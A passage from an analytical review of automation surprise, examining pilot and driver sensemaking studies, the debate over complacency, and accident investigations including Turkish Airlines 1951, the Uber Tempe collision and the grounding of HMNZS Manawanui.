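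The captain disconnected the autothrottle and the autopilot and flew by hand. Disconnecting them also blanked the altitude display, and neither pilot could remember the altitude that controllers had cleared them to. They asked again and wrote it down. The captain estimated that they had been confused for three or four minutes, and said "there was no common sense in the whole system".

The crew never found an explanation for all the signs. Instead, the captain put the aircraft into a state they did understand, in which it went where the pilot pointed it. One interviewee described the principle as "identify what you have, not what you don't have".

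The pilots disagreed about when to take over by hand. Some thought a confused pilot should do so at once. Others said that the automation may cope better in some situations, such as sudden turbulence, and their advice was to "sit on your hands" and assess the situation first. Accident investigators have praised the crew of a Qantas flight with faulty systems for taking over by hand, but they named the crew's manual inputs as a contributory factor on an Air Canada flight that had hit another aircraft's wake. Even when taking over is right, flying by hand leaves a pilot less attention for finding out what went wrong, as happened with the blank altitude display.

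### What stress does to reframing

The interviews reveal little about how a surprise feels physically, which can determine whether a person is able to reason through it. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model that combines the data/frame theory with research on startle and stress. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works.

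Normally a pilot perceives something, interprets it, acts and perceives the result, with the current frame guiding each step. Startle or surprise can interrupt this cycle. A loud bang or a lurch startles the pilot by setting off a fast, automatic judgement that there is a threat. A large enough mismatch between the frame and the data causes surprise. A startled pilot may not need a new explanation, for example if the bang was thunder from a storm on the weather report, but a surprised pilot does, and has to work it out slowly and deliberately.

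Both reactions raise stress. Startle does so within moments, and surprise does so because the pilot suddenly has a harder problem and discovers that their understanding of the situation was inadequate. Stress then shifts attention away from what the pilot is trying to find out and towards whatever is loudest or brightest. This seriously hampers the search for a new frame, which has to be deliberate. A stressed pilot is also more likely to seize on an explanation that comes to mind because of a recent experience, even if it only partly fits. If no frame fits at all, the pilot suffers a "loss of grip", in the model's terms, and responds to each alarm separately without an overall plan. Failing to find an explanation causes more stress, which makes the next attempt harder.

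Diarra and colleagues describe an experiment by Kinney and O'Hare that supports the link between surprise and stress. Twenty-two pilots dealt with a simulated engine failure, with or without warning, and with no bang in either condition. Without warning, their hearts beat faster, their pupils widened and they looked at fewer of their instruments. Of the unwarned pilots, 45.5% crashed or tried to land on water, while none of the warned pilots crashed.

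An unexplained event can confuse people even when they are not very stressed. In her thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, Landman (2019) attributes the confusion mainly to having the wrong frame, and not necessarily to acute stress. This matters when choosing a remedy, because breathing exercises might calm a stressed pilot but will not help a calm one understand why the autothrottle has just added power.

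### Measuring startle and surprise separately

In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested whether startle and surprise each take up mental capacity. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight short scenarios alone in a motion simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft. Six contained an unusual event: an engine failure, a wing flap that stuck on one side, cargo that broke loose, a lightning strike, a main display that went black, and a false stall warning. The other two were a normal take-off and a normal landing.

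During each flight, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. A pilot whose mind is busy with an emergency should answer more slowly. The researchers timed the answers to ten numbers after each event and subtracted the same pilot's response time while parked on the runway. After each scenario, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they were on scales from 1 to 5.

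Startled pilots answered more slowly. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and between pilots, each additional point of startle was associated with a delay of 49 milliseconds (p = 0.005). Each additional point of surprise was associated with a delay of 2 milliseconds, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.89). Chen and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.363 for startle and 0.012 for surprise, so a point of startle corresponds to roughly a third of a standard deviation. Neither rating predicted how many answers pilots got right.

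The researchers had expected both to slow pilots down. They suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing, and the details support this. Pilots rated the black display at 3.94 out of 5 for surprise, but it slowed their answers by only 0.17 seconds on average, against 0.13 seconds in a normal take-off. A black display is unexpected but not puzzling, because the pilot can see what has happened and look at the backup. The questionnaire's five statements, such as "I did not see it coming", measure whether pilots expected the event but not whether they could explain it.

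So the study is good evidence that an event does not use up much attention just because it is unexpected. It does not show whether a baffling event does. The researchers also took measurements only in the 28 seconds after each event, whereas the crew with the airspeed warning was confused for several minutes.

Even the result for startle should be treated with some caution. The pilots gave their ratings afterwards, and those who had struggled with a scenario might have remembered being more startled by it. The delays were largest in the engine failure (0.46 seconds), stuck flap and loose cargo scenarios. Pilots had to struggle with the controls in all three, and the study's design could not separate the effect of that effort from the effects of the scenarios' other features. The startle was probably also milder than in a real emergency, since the pilots knew they were in a simulator.

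Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less (a correlation of about −0.6). In the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues, experience made no difference to how well pilots explained the automation's behaviour. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. An experienced pilot may fly a crippled aircraft with less effort, and so have more attention to spare, without being any better at working out what a computer is doing.

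### Making sense together

Chen's pilots flew alone, but most operators have someone to ask. A colleague may hold a different frame or may have seen the one cue that explains the surprise, like the first officer who told the captain about the go-around button. A colleague can also pass on a mistake. The captain who returned to the cockpit and heard that there was a fuel leak might have had a better chance of finding the valve if the first officer had said only that one tank held 600 kilograms less fuel than the other.

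Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, studied 45 transcripts of what crews and controllers said before crashes and near misses, a third of them fatal. They found 172 occasions when somebody raised a concern, and sorted the replies. Some listeners acted on the concern or gave a reason for declining. Others tried to make sense of it by asking questions or adding information. The rest did not engage, either dismissing the concern or acknowledging it and carrying on as before.

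On a cargo flight that had lost engines, the first officer proposed landing at a military airfield, but the captain thought the runway was too short. The first officer asked the controller how long it was instead of arguing. Learning that it was 4,000 metres led the captain to replace that frame and agree to land there.

Operators can discuss a surprise and still reach a false conclusion. In 1979, errors in the navigation coordinates took an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight over Antarctica off its planned route. In poor visibility, the first officer asked where Mount Erebus was. A guide on the flight deck said it was 20 or 25 miles to the left. The flight engineer, who was worried about high ground, looked for landmarks and agreed. The mountain was straight ahead, and the aircraft flew into it. By common measures of teamwork this was a good conversation, since someone spoke up, others listened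 and they reached agreement, but they had no evidence independent of the mistake.

In another case, the machine had that evidence. A Japanese controller meant to tell one airliner to descend but gave the instruction to another. The second aircraft's collision warning system issued a command to climb. Its crew, who could see the other aircraft and had a clear instruction from the controller, descended. The two aircraft narrowly missed each other.

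Pandolfo and colleagues conclude that engaging with a concern helps prevent accidents by giving the team a shared and accurate understanding. Their examples make this plausible, but all their transcripts come from flights on which something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they cannot show how often crews on ordinary flights dismiss a concern and come to no harm. The researchers also knew how each flight had ended when they judged whether somebody had listened well.

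### Surprise without anything to do

People also make sense of surprises when nobody is in danger and they cannot control the vehicle. In *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove 20 people along Dutch motorways in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a human driver behind a partition. The participant sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel, a screen showing the road ahead, and a tablet playing funny animal videos. Each person rode a 17-kilometre route twice, once with a wristband that vibrated before certain manoeuvres. The researchers told the driver to change lanes, overtake, and brake suddenly near a speed camera. Afterwards they interviewed the participants about what they had noticed.

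Some people were surprised even though the car was driving properly. One could not understand why the car braked sharply when there was no car in front. Another saw a slow vehicle ahead and waited in vain for the car to overtake. People pieced together explanations from the car's movement, the traffic and their knowledge of the area.

Participants paid very different amounts of attention. One spent 0.4% of a ride looking around and another spent 66%, and these habits were fairly stable from one ride to the next. Those who watched the road formed their own opinions of what the car ought to do, which made them more likely to notice when it did something else. One participant who had mostly watched the videos said there had been no need to predict anything. Another looked up, realised that the car had reached a different place, and felt "overwhelmed".

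The data/frame theory would predict this. A person with no expectations about the next lane change cannot be surprised by it, so someone who is never surprised may simply not be following the drive. This hardly matters for a passenger, but a driver at SAE Level 3 may have to take over without having followed the drive.

The study supports only a modest claim about how surprise feels. The researchers identified the surprises themselves when they analysed the interviews. They deliberately did not define automation surprise for the participants or ask them to point out surprising events. A person was also doing the driving, so any odd behaviour was human behaviour that the participants had agreed to imagine as a machine's.

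### Can anyone test for a frame?

In nearly all of this research, researchers infer the operator's frame after the event from what the operator did or later said. This makes the theory hard to refute. On this account, the pilots shut down the healthy engine because they were stuck in the "leak" frame. If they had found the faulty valve, the explanation would have been that they questioned the frame and replaced it. The theory can explain either outcome, but it did not predict which would occur.

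These terms can also become too broad. In Klein's version, preserving a frame meant explaining away data that did not fit. Rankin and colleagues apply the term to the crew who forgot the second autopilot, although those pilots had almost nothing to explain away, because the aircraft at first behaved as they expected. The researchers acknowledge this and widen the definition. But if "preserving a frame" covers both explaining away evidence and having none, it no longer distinguishes a problem with the pilot's thinking from a problem with the display. The researchers also say their general findings still need validation.

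A fair test has to set people's expectations first and then predict their behaviour. Landman did this in a simulator and again in a real aircraft. She misled participants about which way the aircraft was banking, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt. Some steered the wrong way even with the correct information in front of them, as predicted if a frame affects how people read an instrument. They did so too quickly for her to attribute the errors to being overwhelmed by startle. Some participants then took a considerable time to correct themselves.

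In another of her experiments, 20 pilots had refresher training in recovering from a particular loss of control and then faced it in the simulator. When the loss of control was unexpected, they followed the procedure significantly less well and reported more confusion.

Landman controlled what people expected, so it is hard to dismiss these results as storytelling. They confirm that expectations change what people see and do. But a belief about which way the wings are tilted is a very small frame, and a simpler theory of expectation would have predicted the same errors. The more distinctive claims, that people elaborate, compare and finally abandon explanations, still rest mostly on interviews. In a stronger test, researchers would lead crews to expect different causes, then give them all the same puzzling fault. They would record in advance which instruments they predict each group will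 check and which it will miss.

De Boer and Dekker took another approach, using their survey of Dutch airline pilots to test whether Rankin's model or an explanation based on complacency fitted the surprises better.

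## How common are surprises, and are complacent operators to blame?

Researchers had mostly studied automation surprise in simulators. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed pilots to find out how often it happens on ordinary flights. They recruited respondents through the Dutch Airline Pilots Association, pilots' websites and pre-flight crew briefings. Just over half of the 200 respondents were captains, and the median experience was 7,500 flying hours.

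### Three surprises a year

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) estimate that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one per hundred flights. About 90% of the surprises did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

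If a pilot has three surprises a year and a tenth of them put the aircraft in an undesired state, that happens on average once every three years and four months. *Models of Automation Surprise* rounds this to one reportable event about every three years. De Boer and Hurts put the interval at one to three years. An interval of one year would require a third of all surprises to be reportable, so it presumably rests on a broader view of what pilots should report.

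These numbers are small for one pilot but add up across an airline. At the Dutch rate, an airline with 3,500 pilots would have about 10,500 surprises a year, about 1,050 of them involving an undesired aircraft state. Two pilots on the same flight may both count the same event, but even half of 1,050 is more than one a day.

The estimate relies on pilots' memories, and pilots probably forget many surprises that last a fraction of a second, which would make the estimate too low. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that it could also be too high, because pilots who had a surprise to report may have been more willing to take part.

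More recent surveys can't be used to update the figure, because they measure whether a pilot has ever had such an experience and they count more kinds of event. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, found that 91% of 239 pilots at a large European airline had experienced startle or surprise in flight, though only about 7% of the airline's pilots responded. The share was 95% among the 92 commercial, military and private pilots surveyed by Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, and 96% among the 234 helicopter pilots surveyed by Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues (2025). All three surveys include events unrelated to automation, such as bird strikes. But Ko's respondents did rate automation surprises among the events with the highest mental workload, along with system malfunctions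 and severe turbulence, so a surprise can be demanding even if it ends harmlessly. Comparable yearly rates for drivers are hard to find.

De Boer and Hurts also found three conditions that make surprises more frequent: less flying experience, more complex flight control modes, and duty periods of over eight hours. The effect of experience makes sense if it teaches pilots what the automation usually does, even if it doesn't teach them why.

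De Boer and Hurts conclude that surprises result from complex systems and interfaces rather than from cognitive errors. A 2013 report by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), supports this. The team called pilots' errors with flight management systems noteworthy and added that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training", which it took as a sign that the systems were complex and needed remedies besides training. Complexity does not explain the effect of long duty periods as easily, because the interface is no more complex in the ninth hour than in the first, but the pilot is more tired and may be checking it less.

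### Two explanations

The idea that operators check automation too little has a long history in aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) turned it into a detailed model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which reviews experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. The first is complacency, which means checking automation less than its reliability warrants, usually because of excessive trust. The second is automation bias, which means relying on the automation's output instead of looking for information oneself.

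Parasuraman and Manzey's model works as a loop. Suppose an autopilot has levelled off at the selected altitude on several hundred flights. Nothing has contradicted the pilot's trust, so the pilot gradually checks the altimeter less, a tendency known as "learned carelessness". When a radio call or a checklist also needs attention, the pilot neglects the altimeter. If the aircraft then fails to level off, the pilot notices late. Even one such failure may reduce the pilot's trust considerably. Parasuraman and Manzey judge the pilot's attention against an ideal way of dividing it, which is why De Boer and Dekker call the model normative.

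The rival model is the sensemaking model by Rankin and colleagues, in which a pilot keeps an explanation until it differs too much from what they observe. De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions from the two models and compared them with the answers of the 180 pilots who had described a surprise.

| Question | Prediction from the complacency model | Prediction from the sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
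|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, possibly by a lot after a single event | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% chose the upper half of the scale for lost trust |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alerting system or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot; 7% an alerting system; 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and a lack of situation awareness | A lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge; 38 pilots named too much trust or complacency, and 25 a lack of situation awareness |

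De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits on all three points, and that automation surprise is rarely caused by individual under-performance. If they are right, airlines should put less effort into warning pilots against complacency and more into improving the automation's design and pilots' understanding of it. But each of the three results is weaker than it looks.

### Trust and discovery

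Of the pilots, 59% reported no loss of trust and 41% reported at least some. The 59% are only weak evidence against the complacency model, because in that model trust may fall but does not have to. For example, the pilot whose aircraft turned back towards the start of a new approach understood why at once, and so had no reason to trust the autopilot less.

A bigger difficulty is that the survey asked pilots how they felt, while complacency concerns what people do. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens separates trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is behaviour, and the two are often only weakly correlated. People use automation they distrust when they are busy or their employer requires it, and ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves. De Boer and Dekker note that researchers have not established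 a strong link between high stated trust and poor monitoring, but conclude that asking pilots about trust is at least consistent with earlier studies. If the link is weak, though, we can't tell much from the answers about whether these pilots had been checking their instruments.

The result on discovery is biased because the survey covered only surprises that pilots could recall. It therefore missed the cases where a pilot never noticed that the automation had done something odd, which are the cases where complacency would have done the most harm.

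The gap between 89% and 5% is also odd. If two pilots share a flight deck and each is equally likely to notice a surprise first and point it out to the other, each should remember about as many surprises that a colleague pointed out as surprises they discovered themselves. Perhaps both pilots often notice at the same moment, or the second pilot is told so quickly that it does not feel like a surprise. Or perhaps people remember their own discoveries better. De Boer and Dekker consider a version of this last explanation, in which pilots protect their self-esteem by taking credit for solving the problem. They call it "slightly far-fetched", but the imbalance makes it more believable.

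The low figure for alerting systems may have more to do with how cockpits work than with how pilots think. Many surprises occur while everything is working as designed, so there is no fault for an alarm to detect.

### What pilots meant by a malfunction

Neither model predicted that most pilots would blame a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this answer and count it as support for sensemaking. They point out that a pilot who reports a malfunction might mean that the system was broken, that it worked as built but not as the designer intended, or that it did something the pilot wrongly thought it should not do. They consider the third meaning the most likely because aircraft systems have to meet strict certification standards.

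This is a reasonable guess, and the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro studied lend it some support, since the automated flight system or other aircraft systems triggered only 24% of surprises. But the argument from reliability is incomplete. Malfunctions are rare on any given flight, but so are surprises, which occur on about one flight in a hundred. The relevant figure is how often a malfunction is present when a pilot is surprised, and a minor fault such as a false warning is likely to surprise people. The questionnaire also offered "lack of knowledge" as a separate answer. Pilots could tick both, but only 19% ticked that one.

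The comparison with complacency depends on which total the percentages refer to. De Boer and Dekker report the 38 mentions of too much trust as 12%, which is their share of the 315 reasons pilots gave. As a share of the 180 surprises, they are 21%. The 63% for malfunctions is a share of surprises. The 19% for lack of knowledge almost certainly is too, because if it and the 24% for wrong inputs were shares of reasons, only three or four mentions would remain for all the other listed causes. On the same basis, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than a lack of knowledge (21% against 19%).

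That is a lot of people, given that this is a fault people don't like to admit. Answers to a second question, about surprises in general, give De Boer and Dekker's view more support. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), pilots rated lack of knowledge 3.1 on average, too much trust 2.9 and lack of situation awareness 2.6. The sensemaking model predicts this order, but the difference between lack of knowledge and too much trust is only 0.2 points.

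### What the statistics tested

De Boer and Dekker report very small probabilities that their results on trust and discovery arose by chance (p < 0.001 for both). They used a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from the counts expected under some assumption:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here the assumption was that the 180 pilots had spread their answers evenly across the trust question's six options, which would put 30 on each. But 106 pilots chose "trust did not change". That answer alone adds (106 − 30)² / 30, or about 193, to the total of 252, so the pilots were clearly not answering at random.

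But nobody had proposed that the answers would be equally common. The test result also doesn't depend on which answer was popular. If the same 106 pilots had chosen "much less trust" and the counts for the other answers had been rearranged accordingly, χ² would still have been 252, but the answers would have favoured the complacency model. To compare the models, De Boer and Dekker would have had to use each one to predict what share of pilots would give each answer, and then calculate which model's predictions made the actual answers more likely. Neither model is precise enough to produce such predictions.

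The survey is useful evidence of how often pilots remember being surprised and how they explain it. It does not show that complacency is rare. The 21% does not measure complacency either, because those pilots were judging themselves after the event.

### Is complacency a folk model?

Sidney Dekker had objected to the idea of complacency long before he worked on the Dutch survey. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into parts that researchers can measure, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations the models were never meant to cover. They proposed that researchers spend less time inferring states of mind and more time describing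 what people do.

Suppose accident investigators find that a crew missed something and write that the crew lost situation awareness because of complacency. If asked how they know the crew was complacent, they can only point to what it missed. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, takes this example of circular reasoning from the psychologist John Flach and applies it to Parasuraman and Manzey's model. He also argues that these terms do harm outside research. In one criminal case, prosecutors claimed that an operator who had "lost situation awareness" was negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. After an accident, anyone can find something the operator did not know and call it a failure of duty.

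In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust as concepts backed by a large base of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physical signs or people's own ratings, and can distinguish it from a person's performance. If a concept has its own measure, a prediction about it can fail, so the concept is open to refutation.

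Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, continue the dispute by describing the 2004 critique as "thoroughly debunked". They cite Endsley's review of 243 studies, in which situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used objective measures. The average correlation was 0.46, so differences in awareness accounted for about a fifth of the differences in performance. Endsley is not a neutral judge of her own concept, and other researchers have reported weaker correlations, which she and Sasangohar attribute to a failure to match each kind of awareness to the performance it should affect. Still, a correlation of 0.46 is hard to reconcile with the claim that situation awareness is only a label. But it does not support the concept of complacency, which was the critics' main example and which the summary of the 2008 reply does not mention.

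In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker widen their complaint to their whole field, which they argue treats human variability as a defect when systems work largely because people adapt to conditions that designers did not foresee. This suggests that a pilot who skips some checks of an instrument that is nearly always right may be putting that attention to better use.

Both sides are right about different evidence. An investigator who infers complacency from an accident and then uses it to explain that accident is reasoning in a circle. That objection doesn't apply to an experimenter who records how often people check a display separately from what they miss. But the experimenter still needs a standard for how much checking is enough. Someone watching ten instruments cannot look at all of them at once, and should look least at those that seldom change. If one of those fails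 between glances, even someone who monitors perfectly will miss it for a while, so one missed failure is poor evidence of complacency.

### Watching what people do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tried to measure the effect directly in 1993. Forty people used a simple computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any fault the automation missed. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching missed faults than those with variable reliability. Other participants, who only had to monitor the engines, caught faults very efficiently however reliable the automation was.

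Despite the dispute about terminology, this is good evidence that steady automation can lead busy people to miss its failures. It is much weaker evidence that they are careless. The same task was easy for people with time to do it, which suggests that the number of tasks matters at least as much as attitude. Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar conclusion from their wider review, finding that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Designing a job with too many tasks will therefore make operators look complacent.

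Drawing on a review of many experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, Wickens reports that the more of a task automation takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. He gives two reasons. People may stop looking at the process and so miss the failure, which he calls complacency. Or they may see that something is wrong but not understand what the automation is doing, and so intervene too late or in the wrong way. The first reason fits the complacency model and the second fits the sensemaking model. Both models could be right about the same flight, although De Boer and Dekker treated them as rivals. For example, the crew whose Boeing 737 flew past its descent point might have looked at the altitude entry too rarely and also not known that it mattered.

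Drivers supervising automation can see a hazard and still not understand that they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. The researchers had explained the system's limits to the drivers, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

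These drivers were watching, as a supervisor should, so by the usual measure they were not complacent. They seem to have expected the car to deal with the object until it was too late to brake or steer. That could be called excessive trust, and the complacency model does cover people who look without seeing. Another reminder to pay attention still would not have helped, because the drivers were already obeying the ones they got. They needed to know, in the second or two available, that the car would not avoid this object.

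## What happened in four investigated cases?

Accident investigators often have a second-by-second recording of a real event, which surveys and simulators don't provide. They can usually use it to establish what the machine did and what its operators could have seen. It is harder to establish what the operators believed, because some died and the others gave their accounts knowing the outcome.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

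On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The captain was also acting as instructor. The first officer, who was flying, was new to the airline and had never flown to Schiphol. A third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

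The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. The autothrottle used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left marked its own reading as faulty. On this flight, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was correct.

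Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and closes the throttles. It does this when four conditions hold:

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps, which extend from the wings for slow flight, are beyond 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is controlling speed.
- The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

While the aircraft flew level at 2,000 feet with its flaps at position 15, every condition but the last was met. When the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet a minute, the aircraft stopped holding its altitude, the autothrottle changed mode and the throttles moved to idle. As in the Bangalore crash, a routine input had an extra effect because of a condition the pilots did not have in mind.

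The word "RETARD" appeared at the top of both pilots' displays, but no failure warning came with it. Idle thrust also looked right at that moment because the aircraft had to lose both height and speed. Air traffic control had turned it towards the runway so late that it was about 170 feet above the glide path, the ideal line of descent. The Board concluded that this situation masked the mode change. The autopilot began raising the nose to stay on the glide path only when the aircraft reached it, at about 1,300 feet, and the speed then began to fall.

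The crew knew that something was wrong with an altimeter. Landing gear warnings had sounded several times during the descent, while the aircraft was still far too high to land, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". Shortly after the throttles closed, the third pilot said that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. But the manuals they used in flight did not mention what a bad reading would do to the autothrottle, and their training had not covered it, so they had no reason to connect the altimeter fault with the engines.

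At 10:25:23, about 750 feet above the ground, the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist, and the third pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. Nobody reacted until 10:25:47, when the aircraft was at 460 feet and the control columns shook to warn of an approaching stall.

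The first officer immediately pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, which presumably interrupted the push, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. In retard mode, it does this whenever the pilot stops pushing, unless someone disconnects it. Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment had also left out disconnecting the autothrottle when describing an abandoned takeoff. The crew of flight 1951 disconnected it after three seconds but did not apply full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

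The airline's rules required crews to break off an approach in poor visibility if they had not finished preparing for the landing by 1,000 feet. This crew could have followed the rule without understanding the fault, but they called out 1,000 feet and carried on. The Board blamed the accident on both the altimeter's effect on the autothrottle and the crew's failure to monitor speed and recover correctly. These findings are compatible because the pilots could have seen the speed falling, even though they could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false height.

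Boeing had also relied on pilots to notice. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which the same mode had engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. From 2006, new 737s had software that compared the two altimeters and blocked the mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use the software because they had another manufacturer's autothrottle. Tests after the accident showed that even the newer software did not always prevent the mode from engaging.

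A week after the crash, Boeing sent the known facts to every airline flying the 737. It later announced it would look into a similar comparison for the older autothrottle. The Board asked Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning, and asked regulators to make stall recovery part of pilots' recurrent training. Under the existing rules, a captain could go many years without practising it.

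### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. One employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, obtained the system's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified Herzberg:

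| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
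| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict a path, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

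At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer round her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the 7 metres per second squared Uber allowed the system. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its engineers had built in a one-second delay, called "action suppression", during which the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

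After the delay, the system would brake as hard as it was allowed to, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The standard formula for braking gives a rough idea of what this rule cost:

v² = u² − 2ad

Here u is the starting speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43 miles per hour (19.3 metres per second), and from the recorded speeds it had about 22 metres to go. Constant braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour and given Herzberg almost half a second more to get clear. This estimate is optimistic, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber limited how abruptly the system could apply them. It still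 shows why it is a poor rule to brake only when braking can prevent the collision.

The operator could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, but she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone's records showed it was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that she had been watching the tablet displaying the driving system's status, but the tablet had shown nothing that needed her input for the previous 19 minutes.

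The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. An inward-facing camera recorded the inattention itself, so the critics' charge of circular reasoning does not apply to that part of the finding. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 of those glances came in the last three minutes. The video does not show why she looked away. After completing the route 73 times with the system driving, she may have come to trust it, or she may just have been bored.

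An alert at the first sign of trouble, or a colleague in the car, might have made the operator look up. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The company could review video of its operators afterwards but rarely did. It had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulations that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably too favourable.

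After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. It also made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. According to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

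### HMNZS Manawanui

HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, was surveying uncharted water beside a reef in Samoa on 5 October 2024. It had two azimuth thrusters, swivelling propellers that both drive and steer the ship. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the evening from the voyage recorder, which stored bridge audio and the thrusters' positions.

At 18:11 the officer in charge of the ship turned it by hand onto a course of 340 degrees, towards the reef. About two minutes later the ship was back on autopilot. The Court inferred this from how the thrusters were moving, because on autopilot one thruster does most of the steering while the other points straight along the ship. At 18:14:47 the officer tried to turn right, away from the reef, using the thruster controls, but the thrusters did not respond and the autopilot held the ship on 340 degrees.

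The officer increased the power and the angle, and at 18:15:57 told the supervising officer that there was "no steering to starboard". They tried reversing and soon had the controls set to full power astern, but the thrusters were still pushing ahead, so the ship sped up. At 18:17:59 it hit the reef at 10.7 knots, up from about 6 knots when the trouble began.

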